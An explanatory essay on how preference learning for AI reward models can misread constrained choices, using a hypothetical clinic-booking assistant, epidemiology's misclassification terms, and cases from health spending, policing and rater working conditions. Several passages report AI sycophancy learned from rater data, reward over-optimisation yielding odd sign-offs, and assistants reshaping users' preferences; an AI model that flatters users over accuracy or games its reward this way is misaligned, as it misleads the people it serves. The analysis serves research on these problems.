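# Learning preferences from constrained choices, and what epidemiology's methods for misclassification can add

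## What does a recorded choice say about a preference?

Preference learning means fitting a model of what people want to their comparisons, ratings, choices or demonstrations. AI developers use it when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. They fit a reward model, which scores outputs or actions by estimating how much people prefer them, and then train the AI system to earn high scores. This approach infers preferences from records of behaviour, which can be misleading. Epidemiologists, who study health and disease in populations, have long worked with records that are wrong more often for some groups than for others, and they have methods for estimating how much such errors change a result.

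In a hypothetical case, a health service runs an assistant that offers patients appointments and learns from booking records whether they prefer clinic visits or remote consultations. Half the patients live near a clinic and half live far away. In each group, 60% prefer the clinic, meaning they would book it if it were as easy to reach as it is for patients who live nearby. Many of the distant patients cannot make the journey, so they book a remote consultation. The log records their bookings in the same way as those of nearby patients who prefer remote consultations.

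The distant patient made a constrained choice, one that would have been different if access, cost or social pressure had not limited the person. The target preference is the one a study or system is meant to recover, and defining it means stating the conditions under which the person would choose. The condition used here is easy travel, but others are possible, and people dispute which should count. With easy travel, 60% of people in each half of the population would choose the clinic, but the log contains too few clinic bookings to show this.

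### How human data becomes a reward model

Much of the data behind chatbots comes from paid raters who compare two things at a time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence task description, then several hundred to several thousand pairs of video clips of simulated robots or Atari games. Each clip lasted a second or two, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could pick a clip, call the pair equal or decline to compare, and the researchers discarded the declined pairs. A neural network learned to assign rewards that predicted the picks, while a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot or game player to collect those rewards.

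Chatbot developers use the same method with two written responses instead of two clips, and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" response is only better than the alternative on the screen, and may not be good. Some interfaces let people rate how much better it is on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers often reduce the rating to a win or loss before training.

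Logs of use, such as the booking records, capture choices people make for their own purposes. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta argued that annotators following written guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. They turned instead to the "Love" reactions, shown as hearts, that users can add to a chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a classifier to predict whether a response would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate of hearts. Chatbots trained partly on that score received up to 28% more hearts in live tests, although heavy optimisation also produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The team labelled every message without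 a heart as a zero, including messages that users liked but did not mark.

A demonstration is a longer stretch of behaviour, such as a year of appointments as a patient arranged them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from that behaviour a reward under which it would be preferred. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained a simple classifier to distinguish 4,000 demonstration answers from a model's own answers using eight measured properties, including length and helpfulness. They used the classifier's score for resembling a demonstration as the reward. A model trained to imitate the demonstrations beat its original version in 79.0% of decided comparisons, and further training on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8%. The demonstrations came from another language model, GPT-5.1, so the experiment supports the method but offers no evidence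 about human behaviour.

A learner that has only a fixed data set of demonstrations, with no way to interact with the environment, also cannot explore behaviour that the data do not contain (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*). For example, a patient who never manages to reach the clinic leaves no clinic visits to learn from.

### From a 60% share to a reward gap

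The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952. It gives each option a reward r and makes the probability of choosing A over B depend on the difference:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Solving the formula for the reward gap gives the logarithm of the odds, so if 60% of patients choose the clinic,

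r_clinic − r_remote = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The gap of 0.41 is another way of saying that patients choose the clinic one and a half times as often as the alternative. Only the gap has meaning because, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Training finds this number by searching for the rewards that minimize an average penalty. For each recorded choice, the penalty is −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen option already has the higher reward. If 60 of every 100 bookings are for the clinic and 40 are remote, the average penalty for a gap d is −0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln σ(−d), which is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, or d ≈ 0.41. A real reward model is a large neural network that scores texts outside its training data, but it is trained with the same penalty.

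In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and even switching a robot off as choices from a choice set, meaning the options that the person could have taken or that the learner assumes they could have taken. They model the probability of each option as proportional to e^(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. With two options and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The choice set for a comparison is shown on the screen, but for a demonstration the learner has to assume one, usually everything the person might have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to worse inferences about the reward.

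The model assumes that the person could have taken either option and chose on the merits. A patient who lives far from the clinic and cannot travel had only one option, a remote consultation. The formula then gives that option a probability of 1 whatever its reward, so the booking carries no information about whether the patient likes remote consultations. A learner that assumes two options treats the same booking as evidence that the patient prefers a remote consultation to a clinic visit. Economists have long discussed the gap between choosing and preferring, which Lambert traces to a 1973 article by Amartya Sen.

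Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the assumption in the terms of causal inference. They list three conditions that together let a learner read recorded choices as preferences:

- Consistency: the recorded label is the answer that the person would give to exactly the comparison in the record.
- Unconfoundedness: which comparison a person faces is unrelated to what that person would prefer.
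- Positivity: every comparison of interest has some chance of occurring.

The distant patient's entry in the booking log violates the consistency assumption. It is recorded as a choice between a clinic visit and a remote consultation, but the patient never had that choice.

### Misclassification, in medicine and in preference data

Misclassification is recording a case in the wrong category. Epidemiologists describe it with a test's sensitivity, the share of people with a condition who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without the condition who test negative. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, work through a test with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. If 10 people in 100 are ill, an average of 7 of them test positive, as do 9 of the 90 who are not ill, so 16 appear ill. If 25 are ill, the test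 misses an average of 7.5 of them and wrongly flags 7.5 of the others, so the total is still 25, although 7.5 of those counted are not ill.

Misclassification is nondifferential when sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group or condition compared, and differential when at least one of them differs. Fingertip pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, show differential misclassification. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five models against arterial blood samples from 903 intensive-care patients in England. When the blood sample showed 92% oxygen or less, the devices read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements for patients with light skin and in 7.6% to 62.2% for patients with dark skin, depending on the model. Sensitivity was therefore lower on darker skin, while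 specificity was higher because false alarms were rarer. Both differences arose because, at the same blood oxygen, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin.

The terms apply to preference data if the preference corresponds to the illness and the recorded choice to the test result.

| In epidemiology | In preference learning | In the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| True state | Target preference | The patient prefers the clinic |
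| Test result | Recorded choice | The patient booked the clinic |
| Sensitivity | Share of people who prefer an option whose record shows that they prefer it | Share of those who prefer the clinic who booked it |
| Specificity | Share of people who do not prefer an option whose record shows that they do not | Share of those who prefer remote who booked remote |
| Groups compared | Users, or kinds of option | Near and distant patients |

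Distance lowers sensitivity among distant patients but does not change specificity, because patients who prefer a remote consultation can still book one. The error is therefore differential and, like the oximeters' error, goes in one direction.

Sensitivity can also differ between kinds of option. Han and colleagues found that their classifier sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal, even an appropriate one. As a measure of whether a response was appropriate, a heart therefore has lower sensitivity for refusals than for other responses.

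The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a rater may have no preference between two responses, whereas a patient always has some level of oxygen in the blood. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions on which they held no stable opinion. In the paper's own analysis, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators also changes whose views remain, so the figure does not isolate the effect of absent preferences, but it shows that verdicts can depend on answers that may not reflect a preference. Sensitivity and specificity are defined only where a person would have a preference under the stated conditions, as the clinic patients do by construction.

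### Random error, disagreement and constraint

A patient who presses the wrong button adds random error. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers uniformly at random 10% of the time. If patients did the same, a true share of 60% would appear as 59% (0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50), and the reward gap would shrink from 0.41 to 0.36. Error of this kind pulls the share towards one half but cannot move it past that point. Random variation around the 59% shrinks as bookings accumulate. By contrast, *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), defines systematic error as error that would remain even in an infinitely large study.

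Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction for raters under stress. If the effects of stress are independent across raters and centred on a stable judgement, averaging reduces them. If stress persistently shifts judgements in one direction, averaging does not remove the shift, even when the raters work independently. The argument is mathematically sound, but the presence of such a shift in real preference data is a hypothesis they propose to test.

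Disagreement between people involves no error. Among the patients who live near the clinic, 40% prefer remote consultations and book them, and the log records every one of these preferences correctly. But the Bradley–Terry model gives the same gap of 0.41 to a population where 60% of patients always want the clinic and 40% never do, and to one where every patient mildly prefers the clinic and books it six times in ten. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of types among raters, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Where people differ, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend estimating preferences for subgroups as well as on average, because a system tuned to the average may serve some groups badly.

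That advice fails when a constraint causes the difference between groups. If a developer fitted separate reward models to near and distant patients, the distant patients' model would underestimate how much they value the clinic, because it would treat the effect of the bus timetable as a preference. Collecting more bookings would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Assuming a rate of random slips would not help either, because such a model assumes that errors go in both directions, and the distant patients' errors go in only one.

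A model can fit the recorded choices well and still misrepresent people's preferences. With two options, the Bradley–Terry model fits every choice share between 0 and 1, since each corresponds to some reward gap. With three or more options, it can fail to fit. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that it fits if and only if the log odds around every closed loop of comparisons (A against B, B against C, C against A) sum to zero. But choices shaped by a systematic default, such as a habit of picking the more familiar format, can meet this condition and still reverse the ranking that people would reach on reflection. By the same algebra, choices would also meet it if a travel burden lowered the log odds of every clinic visit by a fixed amount. The fitted reward would then combine the appeal of the clinic with the difficulty of reaching it, and the choices alone could not separate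 the two.

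## How do access, cost and social pressure get into the data?

Burdens like the distant patients' journey reach a training record by different routes. Lack of access removes an option before the person chooses. Cost leaves the option open but makes it worth less. If losing a morning's wages lowers the reward gap between clinic and remote from 0.41 to 0.11, the share who book the clinic falls from 60% to 53%. Social pressure can leave the person's view untouched and change only the answer, because someone else will see it or reward it. (People may also stop wanting what they cannot get, which changes the preference itself as well as the record.)

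### Health spending as a record of need

The best documented case for access and cost concerns a related problem, medical need, rather than preference. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, outputs and training target of one widely used product. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

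The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

Spending is a convenient stand-in for need because sicker people generally use more care. The researchers tested this stand-in by comparing Black and White patients with equal algorithm scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. But spending differed little: at the median score,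 Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups, so checking it against spending records would have revealed little wrong.

The bias arose earlier, between falling ill and receiving care. Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Without these adjustments, average spending was higher for Black patients ($8,442, compared with $7,540 for White patients) because they were sicker.

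Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list barriers that can remain: distance, transport, the demands of jobs and child care, and not knowing when to seek care. They also list discrimination by doctors and distrust among patients, and cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. They do not divide the $1,801 among these causes, so the case shows the joint effect of access, cost and social relations on a record, but not how much distance or money alone contributed.

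To estimate the consequences, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised Black patients' share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used measured illness, which a working algorithm would have to predict. When the team trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with total cost as the target, 21.0% with the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% with the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the target therefore made a large difference, though a smaller one than in the simulation. Doctors' discretion corrected little of the disparity, since 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation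 that filled the places at random among patients with similar scores.

In epidemiological terms, high need is the true state and high spending is the test result. Because equally sick Black patients cost less, a spending cutoff identifies fewer of those with high need, so its sensitivity is lower for Black patients. Its specificity is probably higher, since fewer Black patients with modest needs exceed the cutoff. The misclassification is therefore differential, in the same direction as the oximeters' error. If spending had been $1,801 lower for every patient, the ranking would not have changed and the same people would have qualified.

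### What has changed since 2019

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients in its national data. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the spending target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

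According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Optum, which sells the product, welcomed the work but called the conclusion "misleading" because the cost model was only one of several elements meant to guide selection, the most important being the doctor's expertise. Its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, said in a statement carried by Government Technology that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The researchers had also found that it predicted cost well, but they objected to using predicted cost as a measure of need.

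Later work showed that the choice of inputs matters as well as the choice of target. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used synthetic patient records that Obermeyer's team had released. They compared two models that predicted future spending. One used 150 predictors, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. Past spending helps predict future spending partly because the same barriers operate in both years. Similarly, giving the booking assistant each patient's address would improve its predictions of bookings but could worsen its estimate of what patients want.

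Spending is still a common prediction target. Medicare Advantage, the private-plan branch of US public insurance for older people, accounts for more than $450 billion a year, and its payment formula predicts spending from historical records. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* warns that this can perpetuate past gaps in access. Tools for detecting the problem have improved. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared three possible targets, including total cost, using a sample of only 1,024 patients. But oversight may be weakening. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, writes that hospitals are adopting AI faster than the governance needed to detect inequity, while federal requirements are narrowing.

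### Raters who please, conform or hurry

Paid raters can pick either response on the screen, so access rarely limits their choice. They face social pressure from the user whose opinion appears in the prompt, the developer who wrote the guidelines, and the vendor who decides whether they get more work.

The clearest evidence comes from an analysis of existing human preference data, cited by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, in which Sharma and colleagues found that a response was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. This preference contributes to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to favour agreement over accuracy.

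Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tried to find the individual labels that introduce bias. An influence function estimates how much each training example raises or lowers a model's error on a separate validation set. If that set contains only helpful answers without flattery, a training label that favours flattery tends to raise the error, so the method can flag it. The team first flipped 4.17% of 15,000 labels to favour sycophantic answers and, in a separate test, 6.56% to favour longer ones. Their method was better at finding the flipped labels than GPT-4o or standard outlier detectors. They then ran it on the original labels in Anthropic's public preference data, and human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled.

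The method had selected those 100 comparisons as suspicious, so 47% is not the error rate of the whole data set. The result also doesn't show why the original raters chose as they did. The label is the same whether a rater picked the flattering answer because they enjoy flattery, which is a real preference though perhaps an unwise one, or because it seemed to be the expected answer, which is a constrained choice.

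Rating guidelines are meant to influence raters' choices. A rater whose instructions favour cautious answers will choose the cautious one, even if he or she would prefer a different answer at home. That label is correct if the target preference is the developer's standard, but it may be wrong if the target is the rater's own taste. Quality checks could also encourage conformity, since a rater who expects to lose work for disagreeing with colleagues has a reason to guess the majority answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that training, qualification filters, feedback and pay all affect annotation quality, but this does not establish how often raters suppress their own views.

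Pay and time limits can discourage careful rating. Checking the facts in a long answer takes minutes, and a rater paid by the item earns less by doing it, so the rater may judge the answer by its length or confident tone instead. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, drew on a survey of 141 papers to build a formal description of feedback in which each answer depends on the state of the human (including knowledge and exhaustion), the interface and the AI agent. They observe that current methods often leave out such context, so training treats hurried and careful answers the same way.

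### The rater state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose testing whether raters under sustained psychological strain favour responses that acknowledge emotion at once, validate the user without conditions and delay any practical suggestion. Strain might carry over from other work, if the same people label violent or abusive material and then rank chatbot answers, or it might arise during ranking, when prompts describe abuse or self-harm. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where reporters and researchers have documented high volumes, precarious contracts and little mental health support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no direct evidence that strain has changed preference labels.

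Even a modest effect of strain on raters could matter. Suppose a fraction f of labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises their probability of choosing the validating response by δ. The recorded probability then rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted reward gap moves from zero to about 0.12. Training the chatbot on these rewards can enlarge the shift. Developers commonly penalize the chatbot, with a strength λ, for departing from its starting behaviour. At the theoretical optimum, a reward shift of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(Δr/λ). If λ were 0.1, the shift of 0.12 would multiply the odds by about 3.3. These values are illustrative, and the real ones are unknown.

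Hiring more raters from the same vendors would add less information than hiring the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the shift harder to measure but does not change its average size. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same raters would not reveal the shift, just as spending records could not reveal the bias in the hospital's algorithm.

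The hypothesis yields five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's taste for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content, and testing it requires records that companies hold privately. The others concern finished chatbots:

- The emotional style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weak on factual questions.
- Models that learned from different rater workforces should differ most on trauma-related prompts.
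- On distressing prompts, affected models should validate much more than they redirect.
- When a prompt falls between a safety refusal and emotional support, they should lean towards support.

The proposed audit would give each model 200 prompts in four categories, collect at least five responses to each prompt, and measure features such as how early the first validating sentence appears. A pilot would apply these measures to three successive training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, to see whether they are reliable and can distinguish the kinds of prompt. Even if the chatbots behaved as predicted, the reason might be that a company chose a warm tone. Attributing the pattern to strain would require rater-level data or an experiment that varied raters' conditions. The same distortion could also reach a model without human raters, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3 and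 could have passed on any bias of its own.

### Experts who work within limits

Demonstrations record what people did with the means they had. A doctor who has no scanner treats the patient without a scan, and a system trained on the chart learns the treatment but not the reason for it. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes more generally that diagnoses can reflect a clinic's resources or a clinician's judgement more than standard criteria.

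The bills that Obermeyer and colleagues studied are partly a record of treatment. At the same level of health, Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A system that learned treatment decisions from such data could learn to refer Black patients to specialists less often than equally sick White patients. This is an inference, because the hospital's algorithm predicted total cost and did not recommend treatments.

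In policing, some systems already in use learn from professionals' constrained actions. Officers can make arrests only where they patrol. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study which found that concentrating police resources in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. In another study they cite, speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after researchers used mobile phone movement data to adjust for actual speeding. Risk assessment tools that help judges decide whom to detain learn from arrest and conviction records, so they can mistake differences in where police patrol for differences in how residents behave.

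Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined how uneven policing can affect predictions by fitting models to 25,918 felony cases from one US county. The arrest data were real, but because nobody observes all offending, they simulated it under a range of assumptions. In some of these, people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend again than people elsewhere of the same age and with the same number of past arrests. This is plausible because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record under heavy policing. Under those assumptions, adding the district to the model made its predictions of offending worse. Since the offending was simulated, the exercise shows how this problem could occur but does not measure its actual size. The models also predict what defendants will do, whereas inverse reinforcement learning would infer what officers were trying to achieve.

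### Limits of attention and self-control

On a social media feed the next item is free and one swipe away, yet the record can still misstate what the user wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user with two decision-makers. The reflective one, system 2, values each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item. Every item also uses up time that the user could have spent elsewhere. The impulsive one, system 1, carries the user on to the next item with probability p, whatever system 2 would prefer. If the visit is worth making at all, the expected number of items is

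1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term counts the items the user wanted, and the second counts those the user consumed after having had enough. Suppose a wanted item is worth 1.5 on average, an unwanted one is worth nothing, and the time each takes is worth 1.

| Chance of still wanting more (q) | Chance of impulse (p) | Expected items | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
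| 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 19, if the user came | −4, so the user stays away |

The two users who average 14 items look alike in a log of average session lengths, but one gains seven times as much as the other. A platform that treated longer sessions as happier ones could raise p, increase engagement, and then lose the user altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the platform's only goal is to benefit its users, so the failure in their model comes from reading behaviour as preference and doesn't require a profit motive. They also stress that some content is like potato chips, which people finish and regret, and some is like salad.

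Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared what young American adults said they wanted with how they behaved on a mock feed. Participants asked for high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the rating service NewsGuard considers unreliable. They then arranged a feed for a fictional person, which was meant to reduce answers given to look good. These feeds were higher in quality than one built to maximize engagement, and participants found them more satisfying. The study had 20 participants and excluded people who showed no gap, so its results don't show how common such gaps are. People choosing for someone else may also follow their ideals more than their own wants.

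A lapse of self-control differs from a constrained choice because the person was not limited by access, cost or social pressure. It also causes a different error in the data. Distance stops some patients who want care from booking a clinic visit, which lowers the sensitivity of a booking as a sign of wanting care. Impulse makes people keep swiping after they have had enough, which lowers the specificity of a swipe as a sign of wanting more. A bus service would help the distant patient, whereas the scroller might want fewer temptations. The patient's preference is also easier to establish, because the patient would book if travel were easy. For the scroller, Kleinberg and colleagues have to stipulate that the reflective self's preferences are the actual ones.

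### Evidence from language-model data

The best documented of these distortions in the data that train language models is a bias towards answers that agree with the user. Researchers have found it in real preference comparisons, although they cannot tell from the labels how much is due to social pressure and how much to taste. The evidence for strain among raters comes from similar kinds of work. The strongest evidence on access and cost comes from health spending, and that on experts' limits comes from arrests and clinical records, so applying either to language models is an inference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the data sets open to researchers typically contain the prompt, the responses and the label, often with a time stamp, but do not reliably identify the rater and usually omit workload, breaks and earlier assignments. Without those details, even a large effect of working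 conditions would be hard to distinguish from a preference.

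## Which preference should count as the true one?

A pulse oximeter's reading is wrong if it disagrees with an arterial blood sample. There is no equally definite standard for checking whether a booking shows what someone prefers, and economists and philosophers disagree about what the standard could be. Some hold that a choice is a preference, so a log of choices could contain slips but no deeper errors. Others hold that a person's preference is what they would choose if they had better options, or what they would want if they had lived a different life.

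### Choice as evidence and choice as meaning

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. At the time, economists explained purchases by their utility to the buyer, which most of them thought was impossible to measure. Samuelson wanted to work from observable choices instead. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, his goal was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left that person better off.

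Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates several ideas that share that name. One is a research programme that gave economists ways to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices and use it to predict choices among options they have not yet observed. Reward models do much the same with raters' comparisons. Another is that economists should accept only choices as evidence. The boldest is that "she prefers X to Y" just means that she would choose X in some circumstances where Y was available. Beck calls people who hold this last view behaviourists, and Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that Samuelson himself was not one.

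Amartya Sen, the best-known critic, pointed out in *Rational Fools* (1977) that if choosing x over y is all it takes to prefer x, then consistent egoists and consistent altruists alike appear to maximize their own utility. Sen wrote that someone whose single ranking had to represent their interests, welfare, moral judgement and behaviour all at once would be "a bit of a fool". He argued that defining preference by choice ignores other sources of information about what people prefer. He also argued that it assumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise in which the person's own welfare is only one consideration. For example, a patient might book a remote consultation to leave the clinic's appointments for sicker people. The booking is sincere, but it does not show that the patient would be better off with one.

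False beliefs can also make choices a poor guide to preferences. Beck repeats an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. Inferring that Sam likes wasabi would lead to bad predictions about what Sam will eat next. Similarly, a patient who wrongly believes that the clinic has closed will book a remote consultation even if he or she would prefer to go in person. *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* (Hédoin, 2016) calls the theory's defenders neo-Samuelsonians. They reply that the theory has never ruled out motives and other mental processes, and that economists mostly have data on choices and are safer not speculating about minds. Beck answers that economists can leave the workings of the mind unspecified and still treat a preference as a mental state that causes choices.

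Revealed preference theory can handle the distant patient better than these objections suggest. In another of Thoma's examples, someone drinks coffee one day and tea the next, because the second day brings an important meeting. The two choices are consistent if the options are described as "coffee on a relaxed day" and "tea before an important meeting". In the same way, the distant patient chose a remote consultation over a clinic visit with a two-hour journey, and the log records that preference correctly. The learner makes a mistake if it drops the journey from the description and concludes that the patient likes clinic visits less. A finer description does not help with patients who cannot make the journey at all, because they had no alternative to choose. Gabriel (2020) notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that revealed preferences are reliable only for choices that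 people encounter.

### Blocked, hidden and reshaped preferences

A constraint can stop people from acting on a preference without changing the preference. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber, 2017) defines a preference as a disposition to choose something after deliberation and with the relevant information. By this definition, people can prefer things they have stopped thinking about or have never heard of. For example, a student who picks Spanish may prefer Sanskrit if they would have picked it had they known it existed.

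Under social pressure, people can hide a preference that they know they have, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. For example, a rater may find a flattering answer worse but mark it as better because that seems to be what the company wants. Here too, the private preference remains, and the rater would express it if the pressure were lifted. Kuran also argues that concealment can change private opinions over time, since people who hear only one side defended in public have less reason to doubt it.

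A lasting constraint can also change the desire itself. Jon Elster called this adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster was criticizing utilitarianism, which judges arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox seems to do him no harm, even though he thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster was describing an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something unreachable, and that his definition does not depend on whether the result is bad for the person.

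Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with the result. Sen, whom Gabriel quotes, observed that a person with a life of misfortune and little hope may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone raised in comfort. Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water in their village and apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme to raise their awareness, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum took this as evidence that the programme had challenged entrenched preferences.

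Baber thinks the women preferred clean water all along and lacked only information about what they could get. Baber gives a similar reading of Nussbaum's case of Jayamma, who hauled bricks at a kiln for very low wages and did not protest at being paid less than men for heavier work. Baber argues that Jayamma would have taken a better job if someone had offered one, but she had good reason to think nobody would, and she preferred a bad job without constant frustration to the same job with it. Baber accepts that preferences sometimes adapt, but thinks this happens less often than the literature suggests.

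Both readings fit what the women did, but they imply different things about what the women would have done if someone had installed a tap the day before the programme arrived. That is an empirical question, and interviews held after the programme cannot settle it. The protests would look the same whether the programme revealed a preference or created one.

Serene Khader takes a middle position in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, formed in conditions unfavourable to flourishing, and might change if the person scrutinized it and experienced better conditions. The process need not be irrational or unconscious. Khader also warns outsiders against seeing adaptation where there is none. One mistake, which she calls psychologizing the structural, is to treat the best of a bad set of options as what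 someone wants all things considered. The same error occurs when a reward model is fitted as if a distant patient's remote booking showed a dislike of clinics. An opposite mistake is to treat an unfamiliar way of life as a deprived one. Some distant patients do like remote consultations, and a correction that assumed otherwise would misrepresent them.

AI systems could reshape preferences. Suppose the booking assistant learns from its log to offer remote consultations first, and after a few years patients no longer think of going to the clinic. Later logs would accurately record preferences that the assistant had helped to produce. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should treat governing how AI systems change people's preferences over time as part of alignment, the effort to make those systems act as people want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI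 Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference the system has induced is not the same as helping someone flourish. Both works are theoretical and do not measure how much assistants change what people want.

### Can a reshaped preference count as misclassified?

Blocked and hidden preferences fit the misclassification model directly. The person's current preference differs from the recorded one, and lifting the constraint would reveal the error. A reshaped preference fits only if we change the definition of the true preference.

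A variation on the clinic example shows this. Of 100 distant patients, 60 would prefer the clinic if travel had always been easy. After years of missed appointments, 12 of these 60 have lost interest in the clinic and would book a remote consultation even if offered a free taxi. The other 48 would take the taxi to the clinic, but only 24 of them currently manage the journey and book the clinic.

If the target preference is the choice patients would make today with free travel, 48 prefer the clinic. Of these, 24 appear in the log as clinic bookings, so the log's sensitivity is 24/48, or 0.5. The health service could check this figure by offering taxis to a random sample of patients. If the target is instead the choice patients would make had travel always been easy, 60 prefer the clinic and sensitivity falls to 24/60, or 0.4. Specificity is 1 under both definitions, because everyone who does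 not prefer the clinic books a remote appointment.

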